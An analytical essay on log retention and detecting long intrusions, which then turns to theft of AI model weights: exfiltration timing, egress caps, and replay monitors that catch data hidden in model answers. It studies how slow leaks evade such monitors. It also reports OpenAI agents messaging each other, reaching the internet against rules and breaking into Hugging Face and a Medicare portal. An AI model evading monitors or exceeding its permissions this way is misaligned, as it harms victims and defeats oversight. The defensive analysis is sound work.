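Lost logs also distort the statistics on how intruders get in. Exploited flaws accounted for 32% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations where the way in could be identified, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Long intrusions are more likely to be excluded from that count, so the figures probably describe short ones better.

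Yoder and colleagues could still attribute the BRICKSTORM intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related threat clusters. Linking an intrusion to a cluster does not establish who was responsible, though, and researchers disagree about UNC5221. Some treat it as another name for Silk Typhoon, a publicly reported group, while Google's analysts currently consider the two separate. A log of the break-in might help settle such a question if it contained an address or tool already linked to one of the groups, but it might contain nothing distinctive.

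### Wiped logs and protected copies

Intruders can also destroy evidence that the victim would have kept. Mandiant warns that when they wipe logs and disguise changes to files, it becomes nearly impossible to work out what they took and when. The BRICKSTORM spies ran scripts with many functions for hiding how they had got in.

Intruders can leave new traces when they clean up. When the spies created an account to install their backdoor and then deleted it, VMware's audit log recorded both actions. Windows can also record that somebody has cleared its audit log. To leave no trace, an intruder has to remove these entries too.

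Log entries are much harder to erase once they have been copied to another machine. Suppose a spy logs in to a server at 03:00, gains administrator access at 03:20 and immediately wipes the log. If the server sends its entries to a central system every minute, the central copy still shows the log-on and nearly everything the spy did in those 20 minutes. If it sends them only once a day, at midnight, the wipe destroys the record of the log-on before it is copied.

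Young's memorandum required agencies to forward logs in this way in near real time, and to back them up promptly to a central log server or to media that can be written only once. Agencies also had to store a hash, a short code calculated from the log's contents, for each finished log. If somebody later alters the log, recalculating the hash gives a different code, so investigators know not to trust the file, though they can't recover the original entries from the hash.

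Agencies also had to set up an alert for when logging stops unexpectedly. The alert may expose an intruder who switches off the logs to stay hidden, which shortens the dwell time and saves evidence.

A protected copy of the logs can't include anything the server never recorded, and an intruder who controls the server may be able to feed it false entries. The central system also becomes a target. CISA's 2026 guidance on logging, quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, warns that an intruder who compromises the logging system could "corrupt evidence". It adds that a central store can be worse than a well-run distributed one if it delays the data or becomes a fragile chokepoint. If the central system deletes records after 90 days, the evidence of how a long intrusion began is still lost.

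### The US federal rule

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Young's memorandum, known as M-21-31, in August 2021, citing the SolarWinds intrusion as a reason for better logging. The memorandum required agencies to keep entries from nearly every kind of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them easily, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. If the second period follows the first, agencies must keep entries for 30 months, enough to cover an intrusion as long as the one at SolarWinds.

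GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for meeting all the event logging requirements, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026. In the memorandum that replaced it, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) wrote that some of the earlier requirements had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". He singled out the storage of vast quantities of logs without a clear use. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12 months after their creation. The rule exempts national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence systems.

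At least one shared service has already adopted the change. Cloud.gov, a government platform that hosts agencies' websites and applications, described 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage in *M-21-31 compliance*. Its *Retention policy* now lists the new periods of 6 and 12 months.

Twelve months of records would cover all but the first 28 days of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. In the exponential example, the shorter period reduces the share of break-ins still on record from 90% to 60%. It is less clear whether agencies will lose that much in practice, because most hadn't met the old requirements. If more of them comply with the new rule, they could have more usable evidence in total, though less about the longest intrusions.

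Agencies still have time to comply. Barmettler (2026) reports in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that the deadlines run from August 20, 2026, when CISA published the accompanying guidance. Agencies must submit a plan within 90 days, by November 18, and reach the "Advanced" level within 320 days, by early July 2027. That level requires 12 months of retrievable logs but only 3 months of searchable ones. Only the next level, "Optimal", requires the full 6 months of searchable logs, and it has no deadline. The shorter searchable period matters little for an investigation, since responders can wait for older logs to come out of storage.

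Gaps in what agencies collect may matter more than how long they keep it, because keeping logs for longer can't help if a machine never sent any. An agency can reach "Advanced" with 90% of its equipment in its inventory and logs from 90% of that inventory. It could then have logs from only 81% of its equipment, and spies who choose forgotten appliances would probably be in the other 19%.

### What investigators gain from a long stay

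A spy who stays for a year also gives investigators a year of behaviour to study. For example, the BRICKSTORM spies worked a nine-hour day that matches office hours in Beijing. A few sessions wouldn't establish such a pattern. If an intruder worked at random times, the chance that n sessions would all fall within some nine-hour window of the day is n × (9/24)^(n−1), which is about 10% for five sessions but only 0.15% for ten.

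Even a clear pattern of working hours identifies only a time zone, and Perth, Singapore and Taiwan are in the same one as Beijing. A longer intrusion can narrow the choice because it spans more public holidays, and investigators can check which of them the intruder took off.

The choice of targets can narrow the list of suspects further. Many thieves might want a stolen password database, but far fewer would spend months reading the email of people whose work relates to China's economic interests, as the BRICKSTORM spies did.

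Mistakes also accumulate. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each day of making a revealing mistake, such as connecting from an address that investigators already know. The chance of at least one mistake is 13% over 14 days and 98% over 393 days. But if the victim keeps logs for 90 days, investigators can see only the mistakes from the last 90 days, and the chance of at least one in that period is 60%.

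Logs can cover an intruder's behaviour for no longer than the dwell time or the retention period, whichever is shorter. If logs are kept for 90 days, a 90-day intrusion and a 393-day intrusion both leave 90 days of logged behaviour, but only the shorter one leaves a record of the break-in. Any older evidence has to come from records that last longer, such as backups, file dates and the User Access Log.

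A long stay helps attribution most when the intruder is still active when detected, because the surviving logs then contain plenty of recent behaviour. It also helps when one responder, such as Mandiant, investigates many victims of the same group and can combine their evidence, which a company investigating alone can't do. If each BRICKSTORM victim has a 20% chance of still having a record of the break-in, and those chances are independent, a responder with ten victims has about a 90% chance of finding a record of at least one break-in.

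Lost logs matter more when the thief left long ago, because the thief is no longer doing anything that new logs could record. In the invented case of the thief who copied a database on March 4 and left the same day, an administrator noticed the transfer in old firewall records on September 1. If the company had deleted its firewall records after 90 days, it would have lost the entry for the transfer on June 2. The administrator would have found nothing, and the dwell time would still be increasing.

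### Naming the intruder and listing what they took

Investigators can know exactly what was stolen without identifying the intruder, or the reverse, because the two findings need different evidence. One distinctive mistake or a few weeks of behaviour may be enough to link an intrusion to a known group, so investigators can sometimes identify the intruder from a partial record. To establish everything that was taken, they need a complete record, because files may have left the network on any of the missing days.

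In the SolarWinds case, the US government named a culprit although the company couldn't determine what was in the files the intruder had moved. Sophos' investigators could often establish that data had been stolen but not who took it.

Ransomware cases show that missing logs can leave a victim unsure whether any data was stolen, even when a ransom note names the attackers. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.8% of its ransomware cases, or 53.9% if possible theft is included. A lack of firewall logs was part of the reason for the uncertainty in most of the uncertain cases.

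Mandiant warns that organisations without definitive evidence may have to assume that the intruder took everything within reach, and tell customers and regulators so. After a 393-day intrusion, a company with 90 days of complete logs can list what the intruder took during the last three months, but may have to make that assumption about the ten months before.

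## Whether model weights could be copied out before anyone notices

Somebody who steals an AI model needs only one complete copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The thief can then run the model on other computers, beyond the owner's control, and doesn't need to come back. Spies who read a company's email, by contrast, gain from every extra day of access.

### Stopping the thief and naming the thief

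A thief with 95% of a model's weights may have little of value, whereas a spy with 95% of a company's email has most of what there was to take. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy of the weights is worth far less than a full one. On that assumption, a developer that notices the theft on the last day of copying can still prevent most of the harm, but a day later it can no longer stop the theft.

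An owner who discovers a theft only after the weights have been copied can no longer stop it, but may still be able to find out who did it while the logs and other traces remain. Once those are gone, the owner can only hope that the stolen model turns up somewhere and that a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, identifies it.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because a large file takes time to copy. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, add that an inference server, a computer that holds the weights and produces the model's answers, does a narrow and predictable job, so odd behaviour should stand out. But data centres that serve popular models often have to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. A company can keep most secret designs on machines that send almost nothing to the outside world, but a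 developer that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on the servers that answer customers.

### How long the copying takes

The time to copy a file depends on its size and on how fast the data leaves:

copying time = size ÷ rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying one out at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Brown and colleagues base their calculations on a model similar to GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes.

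| Rate (megabits per second) | 1 terabyte | 3.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 days | 333 days |
| 10 | 9 days | 33 days |
| 100 | 22 hours | 3.3 days |
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 8 hours |

Brown and colleagues also found that thieves could shrink a model much further than companies do for everyday use, which could cut the time needed to steal it from months to days.

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anybody can respond, while one that lasts days or weeks gives the security team a chance to intervene. If a theft takes months or years, the model may have lost most of its value by the time the copy is complete. Slowing the thief down can therefore help even if nobody ever notices the theft, as long as better models come out in the meantime.

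How quickly a thief can copy out a model depends on the combined upload rate of all the machines the thief controls. If 10,000 servers hold the same model, each could send a different ten-thousandth of it. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

If p is the daily detection chance and T is the number of days the thief needs, then:

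chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − p)^T

If the chance of detection is 1% each day, a thief who needs 10 days has a 90% chance (0.99^10) of finishing undetected. One who needs 100 days has a 37% chance.

Nobody has published the daily chance that an AI developer detects an intruder. Incident responders do publish dwell times, which imply a daily chance of detection, p, for their own cases if p is the same every day. Half of intrusions are still hidden after the median dwell time, so (1 − p)^median = 0.5 and p = 1 − 0.5^(1/median). For a median of 14 days, p is 4.8%. If the published figure is a mean, p is 1 ÷ mean.

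| Source of the estimate | Daily detection chance | Chance of finishing a 10-day copy unnoticed | Chance of finishing a 100-day copy unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all 2025 cases (median 14 days) | 4.8% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Mandiant, espionage cases (median 122 days) | 0.57% | 94% | 57% |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM cases (mean 393 days) | 0.25% | 97% | 78% |
| Assumption by Brown and colleagues | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

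Slowing a thief down helps a developer much more if the developer is good at noticing intruders. In the first row, stretching the theft from 10 days to 100 makes detection almost certain. If the thief is as hard to find as the BRICKSTORM spies, the same delay still leaves a better than three in four chance that the theft goes undetected.

Under the same formula, a developer needs a daily detection chance of about 21% to have a 90% chance of catching a thief before a 10-day copy is finished, or about 2.3% for a 100-day copy. A constant 21% daily chance gives a median dwell time of three days, the figure Sophos reports for its mostly small clients, and a constant 2.3% gives a median of 30 days.

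T should also include the time the thief spends in the network before the copying starts. If a spy with a 0.57% daily chance of detection needs 30 days to reach the weights and 10 more to copy them, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 80%, compared with 94% if only the copying time is counted.

These percentages are illustrations, not reliable forecasts. Right truncation, intrusions that are never found, and ransom notes, which a thief who wants the weights in secret won't send, probably all make p look too high. But p could also be too low for this kind of theft, because moving a terabyte out of a data centre is probably more conspicuous than reading email, and AI developers may watch their networks more closely than the average victim does.

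Assuming a constant daily chance of detection also fits the data badly. With a median of 14 days, only about 1 intrusion in 8,000 would last longer than six months, but 12% of Mandiant's 2025 cases did. A thief good enough to reach a leading model's weights is more likely to be among the intruders who are hard to find, so the 0.7% in the first row is almost certainly too low for such a thief.

Brown and colleagues' own figure of 0.1% is also an assumption. They call it "highly situational" and expect attackers to adjust their activity to keep it low. It implies an average of 1,000 days until detection, more than twice the BRICKSTORM average.

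The same formula roughly estimates the chance of attribution once the thief has gone. Suppose the developer keeps its logs for 90 days, and its daily chance of detection is 0.57% during a 10-day copy and a tenth of that after the thief leaves, because nothing suspicious is happening any more. The developer then has a 5.5% chance of noticing during the copying and a 4.7% chance of noticing in the next 90 days. In about 90% of such thefts, the last log entry about the copying would expire before anyone had looked at it. If the thief stayed in the network for the whole 100 days, the chance of detection would be 43%.

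### When it pays to go slowly

In the table above, a slower thief always does worse, but only because p stays the same however fast the data leaves. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how greater activity can raise the chance of detection. Whether a thief benefits from copying slowly depends on what triggers detection.

If the daily chance of detection rises in proportion to the amount copied each day, copying more slowly doesn't improve a thief's odds of going unnoticed. Suppose each gigabyte copied has a 0.05% chance of exposing the theft. At 100 gigabytes a day, the daily chance of detection is about 5%, and copying a terabyte takes 10 days. At 10 gigabytes a day, the daily chance is about 0.5%, but copying takes 100 days. In both cases, the chance of copying all 1,000 gigabytes unnoticed is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%.

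Most intruders also risk detection every day they are present, whether or not they copy anything. An administrator may happen to look at the right machine, or another country's intelligence service may be watching the thief. Adding a 0.57% daily chance of such detection reduces the 61% to 57% for the 10-day copy and to 34% for the 100-day copy, so the faster copy is safer for this thief.

Alarms with a fixed threshold have the opposite effect. In the next example, one alarm goes off if more than 50 gigabytes of unexplained data leave in a day, and another goes off when the running total reaches 200 gigabytes.

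| Data copied per day | Days needed for 1,000 gigabytes | Daily alarm goes off | Running-total alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 10 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| 40 gigabytes | 25 | Never | Day 5 |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 | Never | Day 20 |

A thief can avoid the daily alarm by copying less than 50 gigabytes a day. The alarm on the running total goes off once the thief has copied a fifth of the model, at any speed.

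Real outbound traffic varies from day to day. If a data centre's traffic typically varies by 10 gigabytes a day, these variations partly cancel out over time, and the total for 100 days typically varies by about 100 gigabytes (10 × √100). A thief who took 10 gigabytes a day would add 1,000 gigabytes over that period, ten times the normal variation. A thief who took 1 gigabyte a day would need 1,000 days to take the same amount. The total over 1,000 days typically varies by about 316 gigabytes, so the stolen data would be only about three times the normal variation. A slower theft is therefore harder to detect, even for a monitor that adds up all the traffic, but this one would take almost three years.

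### Limits on outbound traffic

The simplest way to make copying take longer is to cap the rate at which data can leave, known as an egress limit. Suppose an inference server sends 20 gigabytes of answers a day and has a cap of 25. A thief who leaves the answers alone can take 5 gigabytes a day, so copying a terabyte takes 200 days. Replacing all the answers with stolen data would cut that to 40 days, but customers would receive unusable answers and complain. Brown and colleagues consider rate limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and point to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to cap uploads at the minimum that customers need.

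The cap can be tighter for a service that sends only text than for one that also sends images, sound or video. With the highest values that Brown and colleagues use for the thief's share of the traffic, an uncompressed 3.6-terabyte model would take about 6,000 days to leave a text-only service. If each user also got one image a day, the time would fall to 118 days. Adding half an hour of speech would cut it to 6 days, and adding half an hour of video as well would cut it to under four hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce the finished images, sound and video, so that the servers with the weights never need a fast connection to the outside.

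Text alone can reach a terabyte a day, the amount Rinberg and colleagues use in one example, if a service sends 500 million answers of two kilobytes each. A service that large can't cap its total daily output below the size of a 1-terabyte model. A cap on each server isn't enough by itself either, because a thief who controls many servers can combine their allowances.

Developers have said that they limit outbound bandwidth, but they haven't given enough detail to calculate how long copying the weights would take. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists controls on outbound bandwidth in its report on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The report describes these measures as protection against attackers who don't work for a state.

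Anthropic published a newer account in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of it, lists outbound limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known weaknesses. The protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine new zero-day flaws, and Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. Those state attackers resemble the BRICKSTORM spies, so Anthropic doesn't claim to protect the weights against the kind of intruder that tends to stay undetected longest.

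According to the blogger, Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. New data centres give attackers more targets, and some of the companies that run them have weaker security than others. As developers close off other ways of misusing or imitating their models, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

OpenAI restricted outbound connections for a different reason, to contain its own models. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code. A thief also has fewer ways to get the weights out of a machine with fewer connections to the internet.

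Much of the public discussion still refers to the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise them, a developer at level 3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, one at level 4 can stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop most of those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic's description of its own protections is close to level 3, except that it leaves out sophisticated insiders. Rinberg and colleagues present their work as a way to get from level 3 to level 4 and as groundwork for level 5.

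### Replaying answers on a trusted server

A cap limits how much data leaves an inference server, regardless of what the data contains. A thief in control of the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and have an accomplice collect them as a customer. Deleting strange-looking answers wouldn't stop this, because the altered ones can read normally.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have given each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Rerunning the same model with the same question and seed should produce almost exactly the same answer, so an altered answer will differ from the rerun.

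In this design, the system that passes messages between customers and the inference server records every question, answer and random seed in a log that nobody can change. A separate verification server, which the thief does not control, regenerates a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model. If a regenerated answer differs too much from the logged one, the security team investigates.

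The verification server can check every token of a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times more efficient than writing the answer. It can also check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A thief might attack the verification server instead, since it also holds the weights. But its outbound limit can be much tighter because it only has to report whether an answer passed.

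Running a model again with the same input and seed doesn't always reproduce its answer exactly, even when no one has tampered with it. The chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change which token the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, only one next token ever appeared, and at about 5% there were two. A thief can try to hide stolen data in that variation.

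The researchers therefore calculated the most data that the tolerated differences could carry. They used 500 questions from real conversations and four openly available models, and counted the tokens their checks would accept at each point in each answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, a thief who stayed within the accepted tokens could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of an unchecked answer. With that limit, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

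If the system works as described, a thief who avoids the checks would need at least 200 days. Calling this a 200-fold slowdown overstates the benefit, because it compares this thief with one who fills every answer with stolen data, which customers would notice. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief who keeps the answers readable can use at most a tenth of the traffic. Such a thief would need about 10 days even without replay, so replaying answers would slow the theft roughly 20-fold.

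The number of false alarms the checks would produce is less clear. The paper's abstract says they wrongly flag fewer than 1 token in 100, while its introduction says 1 in 10,000. In a 500-token answer, the higher rate would mean five false alarms, and the lower one would mean a false alarm in about one answer out of 20. Even at the lower rate, a service that checked all of the 500 million such answers it sent each day would wrongly flag about 25 million of them. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately let each developer decide how to combine the flags, because they can't predict how a thief will spread the stolen data among customers and machines.

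### A monitor that adds up evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem. Warr, who works at Anthropic, was also one of Rinberg's co-authors. The paper's monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every replayed answer. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200.

Simply counting answers that differ from the replay would be useless, since between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one difference, depending on the model. The monitor looks at how surprising the difference is. Rounding can easily swap two tokens that were nearly tied, but it rarely makes a clear loser win. For each level of surprise, the researchers first measure how often honest answers reach it, then update the score:

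new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer was suspicious and 0 if it wasn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers are suspicious. The monitor sets λ, the size of its bet, using only earlier answers. If those answers give no reason for suspicion, λ is 0 and the score stays the same.

Suppose 10% of honest answers are suspicious and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and an unsuspicious one halves it. With honest answers these changes balance out on average, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If a thief makes most answers suspicious, the score rises quickly. Four suspicious answers in a row would take it from 1 to about 915. The real monitor averages seven such scores, one for each level of surprise.

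The rule works like a fair gambling game. A player who starts with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 coins, however long the game lasts. The monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm over a bad run of honest answers is therefore at most 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that their estimate of q is too low, for a total of 1%. By contrast, a fixed alarm with a small chance of going off wrongly on each answer will eventually do so.

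The researchers tested the monitor on four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. For each model, they used 250 honest answers to set up the monitor and another 250 questions to test it. They then drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from the test results, with and without an attack.

Against an attacker who doesn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms in the honest sequences. Rinberg and colleagues' checks, set to raise the alarm at the first token they class as dangerous, missed this attacker completely and raised false alarms in every honest sequence. The comparison is a little harsh, because they never recommended using their checks that way.

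If the verification server replays one answer in 1,000, the compromised server will have sent about 14,000 answers by the time fourteen have been replayed. At the rate of the attack that took longest to catch, those 14,000 answers would contain roughly 60 kilobytes of stolen data, a tiny part of the terabyte the thief needs.

An attacker who knows the seed can predict what the replay will show and avoid the differences most likely to stand out. This attacker has to leak more slowly. The researchers tested three speeds.

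| Model | Caught within 250 answers, slowest leak | Middle speed | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor did badly on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B because their honest answers already differed more from the replay, which made leaks harder to detect. As in the example of the noisy data centre, a slow enough leak can be indistinguishable from normal variation even though the monitor adds up the evidence. Watching for longer would not necessarily help, because the score will not tend to grow if the attack makes answers suspicious no more often than q allows. A developer could set q more precisely by measuring millions of honest answers instead of the 125 the researchers used, which might expose some of the leaks they missed.

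The missed leaks would still take a very long time to carry a whole model. The fastest one on Qwen3-30B-A3B leaked about one bit every 33 tokens. If a token is about four bytes of text and a service sends a terabyte of text a day, a thief who controlled every answer would need nearly three years to copy a terabyte. But about 30 of the test answers could carry 256 bits, the length of a typical encryption key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks could still give away small secrets. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key.

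The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, since both attacks relied on extra information about the model's choices that Anthropic's service, for one, doesn't return to customers. But they also favoured the monitor, because the test server handled one request at a time. Commercial servers handle many together, which Rinberg and colleagues name as the most common source of rounding differences. When they repeated their 1,000-answer experiment with a small model on their own machine, only 0.2% of points had more than one continuation, far fewer than on OpenAI's busy servers. The ordinary variation in a large commercial service may therefore make theft harder to detect than it was in the tests.

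The quick alarms also depend on the attacker not knowing the seed. An attacker who has taken over the whole inference server can probably read it, unless the developer keeps the random choices on a separate machine. For this reason, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume the seed would stay secret. Their results for the better-informed attacker are probably the safer guide to a theft by a capable state.

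Both versions of the replay method protect only against theft through the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues list other routes, including backups, developers' computers and stolen hardware, and say that their scheme can't stand alone. A thief who can choose will probably avoid the route that somebody is checking. To protect the others, the developer has to rely on limits on outbound data, access controls and ordinary detection methods, which are slow to find spies.

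Long dwell times can also undermine the monitor. It must learn what unaltered answers look like during a period when the developer is sure that nobody has tampered with the server. If an intruder is already altering answers then, the monitor will treat the alterations as normal. A developer setting up its monitor today would need to know that nobody got in last year, and many of the victims in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases would have been wrong to think so.

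## What is known about unnoticed access at AI developers, and whether a theft could be found later

How long AI companies have taken to notice unauthorised access in the past can help a developer judge whether someone got in last year without being noticed. Little information is public, and none of the four cases below involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. In one, an employee copied files, and in another, an outsider read an internal forum. In the other two, one company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into other organisations' systems.

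| Case | First access | First noticed | Who noticed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI files | May 2022 | Late December 2023 | Google | About 19 months |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI | A few months at most |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12, 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 13 to 16, 2026 | Hugging Face | 2 to 5 days |

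### An employee and a forum

Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During those months he discussed a senior job at one Chinese technology company and began founding another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

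The original indictment, from March 2024, describes how Google found out. Ding had pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. In early December 2023, Google noticed him uploading more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. Google's staff then searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. The table counts from the first upload because Ding was authorized to use the network.

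Google could make that discovery only because it still had the records. If it had kept them for only 90 days, the last record of the original copying would have been gone by the end of July 2023, five months before anyone looked. If it had kept them for twelve months, it would have had records of roughly the last four months of the copying.

Ding's case is less useful as evidence about weights. The jury found that he had stolen secrets about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres. At 5 kilobytes a page, two thousand pages of plain text come to about 10 megabytes, one hundred-thousandth of a terabyte. PDFs are larger, but a monitor that counts outgoing data could still easily miss them but notice a terabyte.

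The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Nobody can calculate the dwell time without an exact date of entry, but it was short compared with the roughly 15 months between OpenAI's internal disclosure and the newspaper's report.

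### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in those tests reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and credits a system that uses a language model to sort real security signals from daily noise. The attack had run over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

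After Hugging Face detected the intrusion, its staff used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to reconstruct the timeline in hours. They could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but even with this evidence they didn't know which model was behind it or who was running it.

OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems, but staff at first saw no connection to the breach. On July 20 they found Hugging Face log-in details among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response, and that the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its records. Herald Business,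 relaying a Reuters report, says the companies were first in contact about the incident around July 20. That fits OpenAI's dates if Reuters' sources left out the customer enquiry.

OpenAI took 9 days from the first compromise to recognise that its own agents were involved, or 12 days from when they reached the internet. Attribution came at most a week after detection, versus about five months for SolarWinds, but only because OpenAI and the victim compared their findings, which a thief would not have done.

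OpenAI also had earlier hints that its agents were accessing systems they shouldn't, but it missed some and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | No full response |
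| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken over an internal system | Staff took the system offline, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

These were signs of related behaviour, since the first three appeared before the attack on Hugging Face. But a team at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet without permission about eight weeks before the company connected them with a break-in. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages in early July.

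The agents were not subtle. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. They can confirm how the agents behaved, but OpenAI is the only source for when it noticed the activity.

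### The Medicare portal

Nobody in Australia noticed the other break-in. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 (still June 18 in California). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

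OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of that inbox, and confirmed on September 15 that the flaw was real.

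The dwell time is at most 54 days, because OpenAI's discovery ended it. Services Australia remained unaware for another 30 days, so a responder working for the agency might well record 84 days instead. The case also does not fit neatly into the usual categories of discovery. As in adversary notification, the company whose agent had attacked the victim told it about the attack, but the company offered help and demanded nothing.

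Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken until September 10 to notify anyone, and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Only OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, so the first account of what the agent had taken came from OpenAI itself.

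### How much developers see of what leaves their networks

In the BRICKSTORM cases, the evidence of the break-in had often expired by the time anyone looked for it. OpenAI still had records of its agents' runs, and it found the Medicare incident by searching them weeks later. Its coverage ratio must have been close to 100%, but it took up to 54 days to notice the incident because nobody had searched the records sooner.

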